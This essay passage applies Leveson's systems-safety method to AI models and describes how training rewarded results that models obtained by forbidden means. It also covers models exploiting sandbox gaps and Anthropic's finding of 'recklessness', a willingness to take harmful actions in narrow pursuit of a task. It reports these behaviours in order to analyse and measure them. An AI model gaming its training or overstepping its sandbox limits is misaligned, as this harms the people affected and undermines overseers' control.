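A defender of Leveson's method could reply that the analyst had drawn the system too narrowly. Training is also a form of control, since rewards shape the model's behaviour and tests provide feedback. The missing constraint would be that training must not reward results the model obtained by forbidden means. OpenAI found cases in which its training had rewarded such results. Leveson's method also allows for people who find shortcuts under pressure, so a component that works around its controls is not entirely new to it.

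This reply is convincing about where the tendency came from, but less helpful about how strong it is or where it will appear next. Two models could face the same gap in a sandbox, and one might exploit it in a tenth of its runs while the other never does. A list of missing constraints would look the same for both, and would include only the gaps that somebody had thought of. AI executives told Mills that trying to limit models' resourcefulness is often a losing game, because people have to anticipate every way a model might misbehave.

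In its investigation, Anthropic compared its models' attacks and found two recurring problems, which varied in severity. The models tended to misread evidence about the real internet, and they showed "recklessness", which Anthropic defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Investigators who analyzed each attack separately might have found a different missing safeguard each time and overlooked these shared problems.

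Investigators can make both findings without a theory of what Claude wants. They can measure recklessness by how often the model takes a harmful action when a harmless one would not complete the task. After a correction, they could close the old shortcut, leave a different one open and measure the rate again.
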